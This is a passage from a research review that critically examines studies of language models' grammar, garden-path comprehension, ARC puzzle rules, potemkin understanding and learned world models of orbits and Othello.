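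This answers the argument about thresholds, since one would expect poor separation whether or not a model has learned the grammar. For the same reason, poor separation is not evidence that a model can judge sentences on their own. Showing that ability requires a separate test, such as the C and N prompt that GPT-4 did well on. Success on minimal pairs also does not establish which rule a model uses, since even Yang and colleagues' 5-gram models did better than chance on some of them.

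### Garden-path sentences

A garden-path sentence leads readers towards one interpretation and then forces them to revise it. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers take the deer to be what the man hunted until they reach "ran". In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) followed sentences like this with questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" They counted "no" as correct, though they acknowledge that the accurate answer is "not necessarily".

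A disputed answer matters less here than in the "kiss" test, because the researchers were studying how the error rate changed between versions of a sentence.

| Change | Example | Possible cause of errors that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the clauses | The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted | Readers don't fully revise their first interpretation |
| Use an unlikely target | While the man hunted the child ran into the woods | Readers assume that whatever is plausible happened |
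| Use a verb that is complete without an object | While the boy washed the dog barked loudly | Readers look for an object to complete the verb |

People saw the words one at a time, for half a second each. They answered 95.4% of simple questions correctly, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, but only 37.0% of the questions about the misleading interpretation. Each of the three changes made people more accurate, and plausibility had a larger effect than the order of the clauses. With plausible targets, the effect of order was not quite statistically significant.

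The models were often more accurate than people, with o1-preview the best at 78%, but models and people tended to make errors on the same kinds of sentence. For larger models, the order of difficulty of the individual items was also closer to the order for people. Comparing accuracy alone would show a large difference between o1-preview and people, but not the similarity in their errors.

The pattern also shows that neither of two simple rules is enough on its own. Reversing the clauses and replacing the deer with a child both affected the models. The first change would make no difference if a model relied only on what usually happens, and the second would make no difference if it relied only on grammar.

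Because "yes" can be a reasonable guess about the deer, Amouyal and colleagues added a test of interpretation that does not depend on the question. They asked models to split each sentence into two. The right answer for the first example is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all the models were more than 90% accurate when the clauses were reversed, though every model did worse on the garden-path versions. Their "yes" answers about the reversed sentences were therefore probably guesses about what had happened rather than misreadings of the grammar. But a model can split a reversed sentence just by cutting it at "while", so the test may exaggerate how well the model understands the grammar.

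People and models could make similar errors for different reasons. People read one word at a time and had five seconds to answer, while the models received the whole sentence and question at once.

### Answering questions while doing sums

People rely more on plausibility when they have to do something else at the same time. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) tested seven models for the same effect. It used plausible sentences, such as "The bartender blended the cocktail", and implausible ones, such as "The cocktail blended the bartender". In one condition, the model read the sentence and answered a question about it. In another, the sentence had sums between its words, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender", and the model had to solve them before answering. In a control condition, the model saw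 the sums but had to ignore them.

The control matters because the sums make the sentence harder to read. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, accuracy on implausible sentences generally fell as much when they ignored the sums as when they solved them, so the presence of the sums alone could explain the fall. For GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, solving the sums widened the gap between plausible and implausible sentences further, although o3-mini and o4-mini still answered almost every question correctly. People showed a similar pattern, with a gap of 2.5 percentage points without sums, 3.5 when they ignored them and 6.4 when they solved them. These figures come from only 14 people, and Emura and Sugawara did not test them statistically.

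The kinds of sentences models got wrong are more informative than the size of the gap. The table shows the answers three rules produce for the question "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?"

| Sentence | Rule: grammar | Rule: what usually happens | Rule: order of the nouns and verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bartender blended the cocktail | yes | yes | yes |
| The cocktail blended the bartender | no | yes | no |
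| The bartender was blended by the cocktail | no | yes | yes |
| The cocktail was blended by the bartender | yes | yes | no |

A model that relied only on what usually happens would get the second and third sentences wrong equally often. GPT-4o made many of its errors on sentences like the third, where plausibility and word order both favour the wrong answer. All three models had particular trouble with sentences like "The chef sent the friend to the gift", which also becomes plausible when its small grammatical words are removed. Emura and Sugawara conclude that, under load, these models rely on both plausibility and the order of the main words. An average over all implausible sentences could not show this, because if there were equally many of each kind, a model that missed half of each would have the same average as one that missed every sentence like the third and none like the second.

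A bias towards "yes", like the one in the grammar study, could explain why the three models made more errors when the right answer was "no". But the models also often answered "no" when asked whether the cocktail had blended the bartender, even though the sentence stated that it had. Reliance on plausibility predicts that error, whereas a bias towards "yes" would have made it less common.

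## Grid puzzles and the rules models state

Emura and Sugawara worked out which rules a model relied on from the kinds of sentences it got wrong. Researchers can also ask a model to state its rule when it answers. A set of grid puzzles is convenient for this because finding the rule is most of the task.

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first of these puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle has a few demonstrations, which are pairs of coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, called the test grid. Many rules fit any small set of demonstrations. Chollet's intended rules use only ideas he considers close to innate in people, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry, and he assumes solvers will prefer the simplest rule of that kind.

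In 2023, Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Vikram Odouard and Melanie Mitchell built ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that people should find fairly easy. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, which makes 480 tasks.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave these tasks to three models that reason before they answer: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to return an output grid and a rule in words. The researchers counted a grid as correct only if every cell was right, and sorted the rules by hand into three classes:

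- Correct-intended rules fit the demonstrations and use the concept the designers had in mind.
- Correct-unintended rules fit the demonstrations in some other way.
- Incorrect rules do not fit the demonstrations.

### Removing the top and bottom objects

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated almost exactly that. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stands for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations, so it is correct-unintended. O3's rule was to remove every object of the smallest size, which does not fit all the demonstrations.

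Colours have numbers because the models received the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. The digits are arbitrary, so a person who saw only coloured shapes could not use Gemini's tie-break. The invented grids below show where the three rules give different answers.

| Grid | Top object | Middle object | Bottom object | Intended rule leaves | Gemini's rule leaves | o3's rule leaves |
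|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 4 cells, colour 1 | 9 cells, colour 3 | 4 cells, colour 2 | middle | middle | middle |
| Demonstration 2 | 4 cells, colour 2 | 4 cells, colour 8 | 4 cells, colour 6 | middle | middle | nothing |
| Test grid | 9 cells, colour 1 | 4 cells, colour 2 | 4 cells, colour 3 | middle | top | top |

Both demonstrations fit either the intended rule or Gemini's, but the two rules give different outputs for the test grid. In the real puzzle, Gemini's output grid was also wrong.

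Different rules can give the same answer on a test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by number and take the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This produced the right grid, so Claude scored the point.

More test grids would not always help either. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, the solver must find the shape at the bottom of the stack. Claude chose the colour with the lowest density, which is the number of its visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. A covered shape has fewer visible cells, so its density tends to be low. According to Beger and colleagues, this rule also works on the puzzle's other test grids. It would fail if a plus sign of five cells lay on top of a 5×5 square. The plus sign has a density of 5/9 (0.56)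 and the square has a density of 20/25 (0.80), so Claude's rule would pick the plus sign.

### Correct grids and intended rules

The table gives the percentage of correct grids at medium reasoning effort. In some conditions, the models could write and run Python code.

| Input | Python | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | no | 77.1% | 66.0% | 60.2% |
| Text | yes | 75.6% | 60.4% | 55.0% |
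| Images | no | 5.6% | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| Images | yes | 29.2% | 5.8% | 6.9% |

People, who saw the grids as images, got 73% right, slightly less than o3 with text input. Some of Claude's errors were only in formatting. When the researchers accepted correct grids in other formats, Claude's score on text without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, while o3's did not change.

The rules tell a different story. The next table covers only correct grids, with text input and Python for the models.

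| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Multiplying o3's percentage by its score, and doing the same for its wrong grids, gives the share of all its tasks in each of four groups.

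| Input to o3, with Python | Right grid, intended rule | Right grid, other rule | Wrong grid, intended rule | Wrong grid, other rule or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 55% | 21% | 2% | 22% |
| Images | 20% | 9% | 20% | 51% |

With text, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right but stated the intended rule on only about 57% of tasks. The grid score is too high as a measure of how often o3 finds the intended concept, because it includes the 21% of tasks that o3 solved with some other rule. With images, o3 got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule on 40.0% of tasks. The grid score is then too low, because o3 often found the concept but produced a faulty grid. The same happened with Gemini (5.8% correct grids and 23.5% intended rules) and Claude (6.9% and 14.4%).

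The faulty grids came largely from poor vision. Models got the size of the grid wrong, placed objects slightly off or confused colours, and a single wrong cell fails the task. Beger and colleagues found visual errors in 49% of o3's image tasks and 77% of Gemini's. If the test is meant to measure abstract reasoning, then reading a grid from a picture is a task demand. Poor vision does not explain everything, since o3 also stated the intended rule less often with images than with text.

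Claude is an exception to the claim that scores on text are too high. By the same calculation, it stated the intended rule on about 57% of text tasks, which is slightly above its score of 55.0% and about the same as o3's rate. Its score was 20 points lower than o3's because o3 solved more tasks with rules other than the intended one and made fewer mistakes in writing out the grid.

Without Python, more reasoning also improved o3's score more than its rules. Moving from low to medium effort raised its score on text from 68.3% to 77.1%, but its share of intended rules only from about 54% to 55%. With Python, the same change raised the share of intended rules by about nine points, so extra reasoning can help with both.

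O3 stated the intended rule in at least one of its four text conditions for 412 of the 480 tasks. It often had the right concept available even when it stated another rule.

### How far to trust the stated rules

These figures depend on how people judged the rules. To check this, four members of the team independently classified 192 rules. Any two of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average, but they would have agreed on some by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

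κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The average kappa was 0.70, which implies that chance agreement was about 49%. This kappa is high enough to support large differences, such as 27% against 7%, but not to rank models a few points apart. Random disagreement between raters would affect the rules of people and models alike, so it could not create the large gap. A tendency among raters to favour rules written in everyday language might add to it.

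It is also debatable which rules belong in the unintended class. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule turns a magenta cell black if it touches a black region that reaches the edge of the grid. For a single magenta cell, this is nearly the same as lying outside a closed shape. If the intended rule is to remove every magenta object outside the shape, the two rules differ on a solid 3×3 block, where Gemini's rule leaves the centre cell unchanged because it touches only magenta cells. Other rules in this class might always give the same results as the intended one and differ only in being worded in terms of cells. Researchers could check this by applying each stated rule to new grids.

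The human data are less complete. Nearly a fifth of people's correct grids came with no rule or one that the researchers could not classify. Leaving these grids out raises the share of unintended and incorrect rules from about 7% to 8.9%. If all the missing and unclassified rules had been unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true difference between people and o3 could be noticeably smaller than 20 points.

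The original study also did not collect rules for wrong grids. People are known to have stated the intended rule on 54% of all attempts (74.0% of the 73% they got right), but the true figure could be much higher. People's correct answers therefore came with the intended rule more often than o3's did, but the data do not show that people found the intended rule more often overall. o3 found it on 57% of text tasks.

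People saw only images, and might have used some of the same shortcuts if they had seen digits. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this, and reply that they are questioning the inference from a model's high score on text to humanlike abstraction. This reply is fair, but it does not support a general comparison between people and models. The digits are probably not the only cause of unintended rules, because when o3 was given images, 30% of its correct grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule. However, o3 could use Python to turn those images into numbers.

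The difference in input also weakens a comparison of the words people and models used in their rules. People used words such as "object" and "square" more often, while models used words such as "cell" and "row" more often. A solver who has just read a table of digits may naturally write about cells.

A model does not always state the same rule for the same task. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 tasks, with text and without Python. The overall percentages were stable, but the rule fell into the same class all three times for only 54% to 56% of tasks. Inconsistent judging may explain some of this variation. Still, if o3 states a shortcut once, that doesn't show that it uses that shortcut on that puzzle.

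The most important question is whether a model's stated rule has anything to do with its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid was the one its stated rule would produce. With text and Python, the grid matched the rule in 98.1% of o3's tasks, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's. But when two rules produce the same grid, a model could use one and state the other, and its grid would still match the stated rule.

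Wrong grids are more informative. O3 produced about 117 of them with text and Python, and about 61 of those came with a correct-unintended rule. At most about nine of o3's grids failed to match their stated rules, so around 50 of the wrong grids matched the unintended rule, though the number could be somewhat lower because the check left out malformed grids. This is strong evidence of a link between o3's stated rules and its answers.

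The rule a model states alongside a grid does not prove that the rule produced the grid. O3 reasoned, and sometimes ran code, before it wrote the rule or the grid, so both could come from a procedure that the rule describes only roughly. Models can also describe a procedure different from the one they used, as one did when explaining how it added two numbers.

### Symbols for digits, and later ARC scores

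If a model relies on the digits, changing them should lower its score. Beger and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment on ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC, and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "@" for 3, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on each version.

| Public evaluation set | Digits | Symbols |
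|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

They suggest that training on ARC puzzles has overfitted GPT-5.2 to the digits, so its skill depends partly on a detail that should not matter. Another possible cause is that models find a grid of punctuation marks harder to read. Shuffling the digits, such as by swapping 3 and 7, would be a better control because it changes which digit stands for each colour but keeps the familiar format. GPT-5.2 still solved about two thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols, so most of its success did not depend on the digits.

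ARC scores have since risen a lot. An early version of o3 scored between 76% and 88% on ARC-AGI-1, depending on its reasoning effort. AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that collects benchmark results, lists a top score of 98.5%, shared by GPT-6 Astra and two other models. By December 2025, the best verified score for a commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 was 37.6%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks.

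ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's top score was 62.7% when the software carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar improvement for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from retaining its reasoning and compressing long conversations. The lower scores partly reflect the test conditions, as the low scores on images do.

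If a model scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, few of its rules can fail on the test grids, but many could still fail on grids the test does not contain, as Claude's density rule does. Beger and colleagues did not classify rules from these newer models. The closest analysis is ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which used AI tools to compare the two models' recorded reasoning with a written strategy for each game and find where the models went wrong.

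Astra's notes may be better evidence of the rules it used than a rule stated beside an answer. It wrote down each game's mechanics in shorthand and could reread these notes when planning later moves, so a mistake in a note could affect those moves. Comparing the notes with its moves, or changing a note to see whether the moves change, would test how much it relied on the notes.

### Correct definitions and wrong uses

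On text puzzles, it was rare for o3 to state the intended rule and then get the grid wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of failure far more often when models defined a well-known concept and then had to use it.

The paper begins with the reason why a short exam works for people. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that takes any relevant example x and returns 1 if x is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it is not. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of examples such that

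if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets every example in the keystone set S right must have understood the concept. Suppose that people only ever take a haiku to be three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, three lines of 5, 8 and 5, or any poem of three lines. A single 5-8-5 poem is then enough to form a keystone set, because only people with the correct interpretation would say that it is not a haiku. A model could have an interpretation outside F_h, the set of human interpretations, such as that a haiku has 5, 7 and 5 syllables and no commas. It would also reject the 5-8-5 poem, but it would wrongly reject real haiku with commas. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, where the model's interpretation f matches the correct interpretation f* on all of S, but f ≠ f*.

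The experiment used a correct definition as the keystone. It tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples of each concept, generate new ones and edit existing ones. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

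The potemkin rate is how often a model is wrong on questions about concepts it has defined correctly. For classification, where a guess is right half the time, the researchers doubled the rate so that guessing gives a value of 1.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers | Range of rates across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 27.5% | 0.47–0.66 |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23–0.62 |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29–0.52 |

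These rates show that a correct definition is poor evidence that a model will use the concept correctly. They are weaker evidence that models misunderstand concepts in ways no person would, because the researchers did not measure how well people do on the same tasks. Many students can define a mixed strategy Nash equilibrium, in which players choose at random and none can gain by changing their odds, but cannot construct a game with a particular equilibrium of this kind. Mancoridis and colleagues answer that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, and their examples look convincing. But they chose those examples to make this point, so the examples do not show what share of all the models' mistakes are ones that such people would not make.

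Some tasks also had requirements unrelated to the concept. A literary example might have to use dialogue and include the word "gravity", and a game might need a table of payoffs with no repeated numbers. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, and Claude 3.5 failed none in psychology. Each model gave only one response per concept, so each of these figures is based on about ten answers.

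In psychology, the right answers for classification were matters of judgement. Models had to decide whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a bias such as "naive cynicism", and the majority view of three psychologists counted as correct. For six of the seven models, potemkin rates for classification were higher in psychology than in the other two fields.

A single definition may also be too small a keystone, since people can recite definitions they do not understand. To address this, Mancoridis and colleagues also required correct answers to some classification questions, but later results improved only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right. A model that is right 90% of the time on independent questions would get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so this standard can make a fairly reliable model look poor.

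### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might misuse a concept because it consistently follows a different interpretation, or because it has no single interpretation. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked them in a separate query whether each one fit the concept, so the test needs no outside judge. The incoherence score is twice the rate of disagreement, so 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means consistency no better than chance.

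GPT-4o scored 0.64 for incoherence and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, but the average over nine models was 0.22. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason before they answer, scored only 0.04 and 0.03. The claim that incoherence explains the failures therefore fits some models much better than others. In psychology, DeepSeek-R1 never contradicted itself but had a potemkin rate of 0.82 for classification. It may have consistently used a different interpretation from the psychologists', but its own examples may also have been easier to judge than the Reddit posts.

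In a second test, the model answers an exam question correctly, then writes related questions, answers them and grades its own answers, including some it has deliberately made wrong. On average, 31% of the grades disagreed with what the model had intended when it wrote the answers, which gives a potemkin rate of 0.62 after doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because each disagreement means that either the answer or the grade was wrong, but the test misses some errors. In one example, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked this answer wrong.

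The argument works if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. But a disagreement could also come from an arithmetic slip, or from an answer that was meant to be spoiled but was still correct. The model had instructions to reject an answer if any part of the reasoning was wrong, which makes such cases more likely.

### Giving the rule back to the model

If a model knows a rule but does not use it, putting the rule in the prompt should help. Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tried this with grammar in *Explain-then-Process*, after noticing that models could explain a grammatical rule and still choose the wrong sentence from a minimal pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, preferred "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes" to "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes". It first paraphrased both sentences, which may have hidden the detail that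 matters, the position of "only".

The researchers had a strong model write an explanation of each rule, then added explanations to the prompt. On difficult parts of BLiMP, GPT-4o got 90.2% of pairs right with the relevant explanation, 77.8% with the explanations of all the rules together, and 75.8% with an explanation of an unrelated rule. GPT-4o could evidently apply a rule when the prompt explained only that rule, but had trouble picking the relevant one from a long list.

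This does not show that GPT-4o already knew the rules, because other models wrote many of the explanations. Those models had also seen sample sentences marked "good" and "bad", so they could have worked out some of the rules from them. A stricter test would have each model explain a rule without examples, then compare its judgements with and without its own explanation.

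## Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

A model trained only on the positions of planets has no words in which to state a rule, so researchers have to find out in other ways what it has learned. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which allowed him to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force

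F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The same law applies to many problems that have nothing to do with ellipses. A model could predict a planet's next position by continuing the ellipse, without ever computing a force, and its predictions would be just as good.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a Transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newton's mechanics or only how to continue the curve of an orbit.

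### Extrapolating from a few labels

Their method, the inductive bias probe, starts from a candidate theory, or world model, that assigns every input to a state. In the simplest case, an object moves along a line with a few positions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares the object to a frog that calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves along a row of lily pads. The state is the pad the frog is on. If it starts on pad 1, both "right" and "right, right, left" take it to pad 2.

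The probe has four steps:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and use these labels to make a small set of labelled inputs.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained model on this set.
3. Have the copy label new inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy, then check which inputs tend to get the same label.

Suppose the small set contains "right" with the label 1 but does not contain "right, right, left". A model that goes by the frog's position will also give the second sequence the label 1, but one that goes by the last word might not. The small set leaves most sequences unlabelled, and the model labels them according to which inputs it treats as similar. Vafa and colleagues don't mark these labels right or wrong, because the theory allows more than one way to assign them.

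They use two measures. Let m(x) be the label a fine-tuned copy gives to input x, and φ(x) the state of x. Averaging over copies and pairs of inputs,

R-IB = P[ m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − P[ m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

R-IB measures whether the model gives the same label to inputs in the same state. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between different states. On the published scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both measures are needed because a model that labels every input 1 has a perfect R-IB, and one that answers at random has a perfect D-IB.

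A planet's state consists of the masses, relative position and relative velocity, which are all continuous quantities. The researchers measure the distance between the predictions for two inputs, averaged over the fine-tuned copies, and compare it with the distance for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. If the trained model extrapolates from the state, its predictions for two inputs should be close whenever the oracle's are.

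### Accurate orbits and strange forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. They turned each coordinate into one of 7,000 tokens covering 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the earth to the sun). The Transformer's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems that were not in its training data. Its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 that of a baseline that repeats the previous position.

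They then fine-tuned 100 copies of the model, each on 100 examples in which the output was a simple linear function of the state. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with similar states.

In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the Transformer to predict the force on the orbits of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the remaining forces poorly. An oracle that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar states predicted them well, so the labels were enough for a model that used the right state.

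To see what law the predictions followed, the researchers fine-tuned the Transformer on about 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. A planet's mass does not affect its path in these simulations, so no model could work out the mass from the positions. The researchers therefore included two known forces from every test system, which left only the distance to account for. They repeated the regression on five samples of solar systems.

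| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the Transformer extrapolates as if it builds a different law for each sample.

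The formulas are good evidence that the predictions do not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that they follow any other law. Symbolic regression returns a formula even for noise. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the sun's mass. If the regression used the same units as the simulation, the formula for sample 2 gives about 0.54 for every planet, and the one for sample 3 jumps erratically with tiny changes in mass. These look like failed searches, and they give no reason to think that the network computes a cosine of a cosine.

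The probe gave nearly the same result for two bodies of similar mass, whose motion does reveal both masses, and the regression returned m₁/exp(r) rather than Newton's law. The researchers also ran a small version of the force experiment on three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the known forces in the prompt. These models' predictions did not yield Newton's law either, although it surely appears many times in their training data.

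### Othello and the legal moves

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to the frog's line and to Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next move from the moves so far. The state in Othello is the position of all the discs, and different orders of moves can lead to the same state. The networks' top prediction was always a legal move on the line with five positions, and was legal between 99.2% and 99.9% of the time in Othello.

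| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without training on moves | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Training the Transformer to predict Othello moves lowered its D-IB and did not improve its R-IB. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves, since that is all they need to predict a legal move. When they fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the right set of legal moves. The Transformer's D-IB was also lower for different boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than for boards with different legal moves (0.63), and the other four networks showed a gap in the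 same direction.

This explanation is plausible, but boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common. A network that represented every disc and treated boards as similar when few discs differed could show the same gap. It would also get a low D-IB overall, because with random labels, the labels of two boards that differ by one disc are as unrelated as those of any other pair. The drop in R-IB with more data is harder to explain this way. The Transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 with 10 labelled examples to 0.58 with 500, so it increasingly gave different labels to sequences that led to exactly the same board.

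The paper's check on whether the probe predicts anything useful is less convincing. The researchers fine-tuned the networks on three questions about the board, such as whether black or white has more discs. They report that networks with better probe scores did better on these tasks, but give the correlations without their signs. The published scores of the ten networks (five designs, each with and without training on moves) give correlations of the same sizes, but negative. The correlations between accuracy and the combined score, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), are about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. An RNN without training on moves has by far the highest combined score, because its nearly random labels give it a D-IB of 0.99.

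Training on moves raised the Transformer's accuracy in judging which colour has more discs from 75.4% to 95.6%, so the network had learned something about the board that the two measures did not detect.

### Continuous coordinates and a short context

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed part of the failure with orbits on the tokens. Each of the 7,000 tokens starts with its own random vector, so the initial vectors don't show which tokens represent neighbouring places. They searched the original experiment's trained Transformer for the direction in its token vectors that best matched the real coordinate. The fit had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. They argue that a network with such imprecise positions cannot compute the distance r, let alone the force. But its accurate predictions suggest that it recovered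 positions more precisely in some other form, which they acknowledge is possible.

In small experiments with sine waves, they found how the error in the map depends on the number of training tokens D and the size of the vocabulary V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the vocabulary therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues made three changes to the training:

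- They gave the network coordinates as continuous numbers, so it no longer had to learn a map.
- They added random noise to the earlier positions during training. Without it, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that tokens worked better. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates won for every size of training set.
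- They reduced the context length, the number of positions the network can see, from 100 to 2.

The third change matters most for Newton's law. If positions are a short time Δt apart,

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + a · Δt²

where a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only two positions has little curve to continue, and the missing piece is the acceleration. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse instead.

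To test this, Liu and colleagues trained linear readouts to predict the force and the quantities that determine an ellipse's size, shape and direction. A linear readout predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the network's activations.

| Positions the network sees | Force, best R² | Ellipse, best R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the longer context also predicted orbits better, so a researcher who chose between the two by prediction error would pick the Keplerian one.

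This is good evidence that the original failure was not a limit of Transformers in general. But the new task was also easier. Each simulation had one planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and the network never had to learn the role of the masses. Liu and colleagues also chose a context length of two because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two positions, which someone looking for an unknown law would not know. This choice still gave the network less help than in earlier work that Vafa and colleagues cite, where a network recovered the law of gravitation with Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

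The two papers also used different tests, so the network with the short context might still do badly on the inductive bias probe. Even the network that resembles Kepler reached 0.9 on the readout of the force, and a network may not use the information that a readout finds, as with the classifiers for "the more, the more".

### What fine-tuning does to the model

Fine-tuning changes the network being tested, and Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this is why the force predictions were so poor. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of extracting the force from the same trained Transformer, using 50 test sets unlike the training data.

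| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout from the positions alone | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear readout from the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

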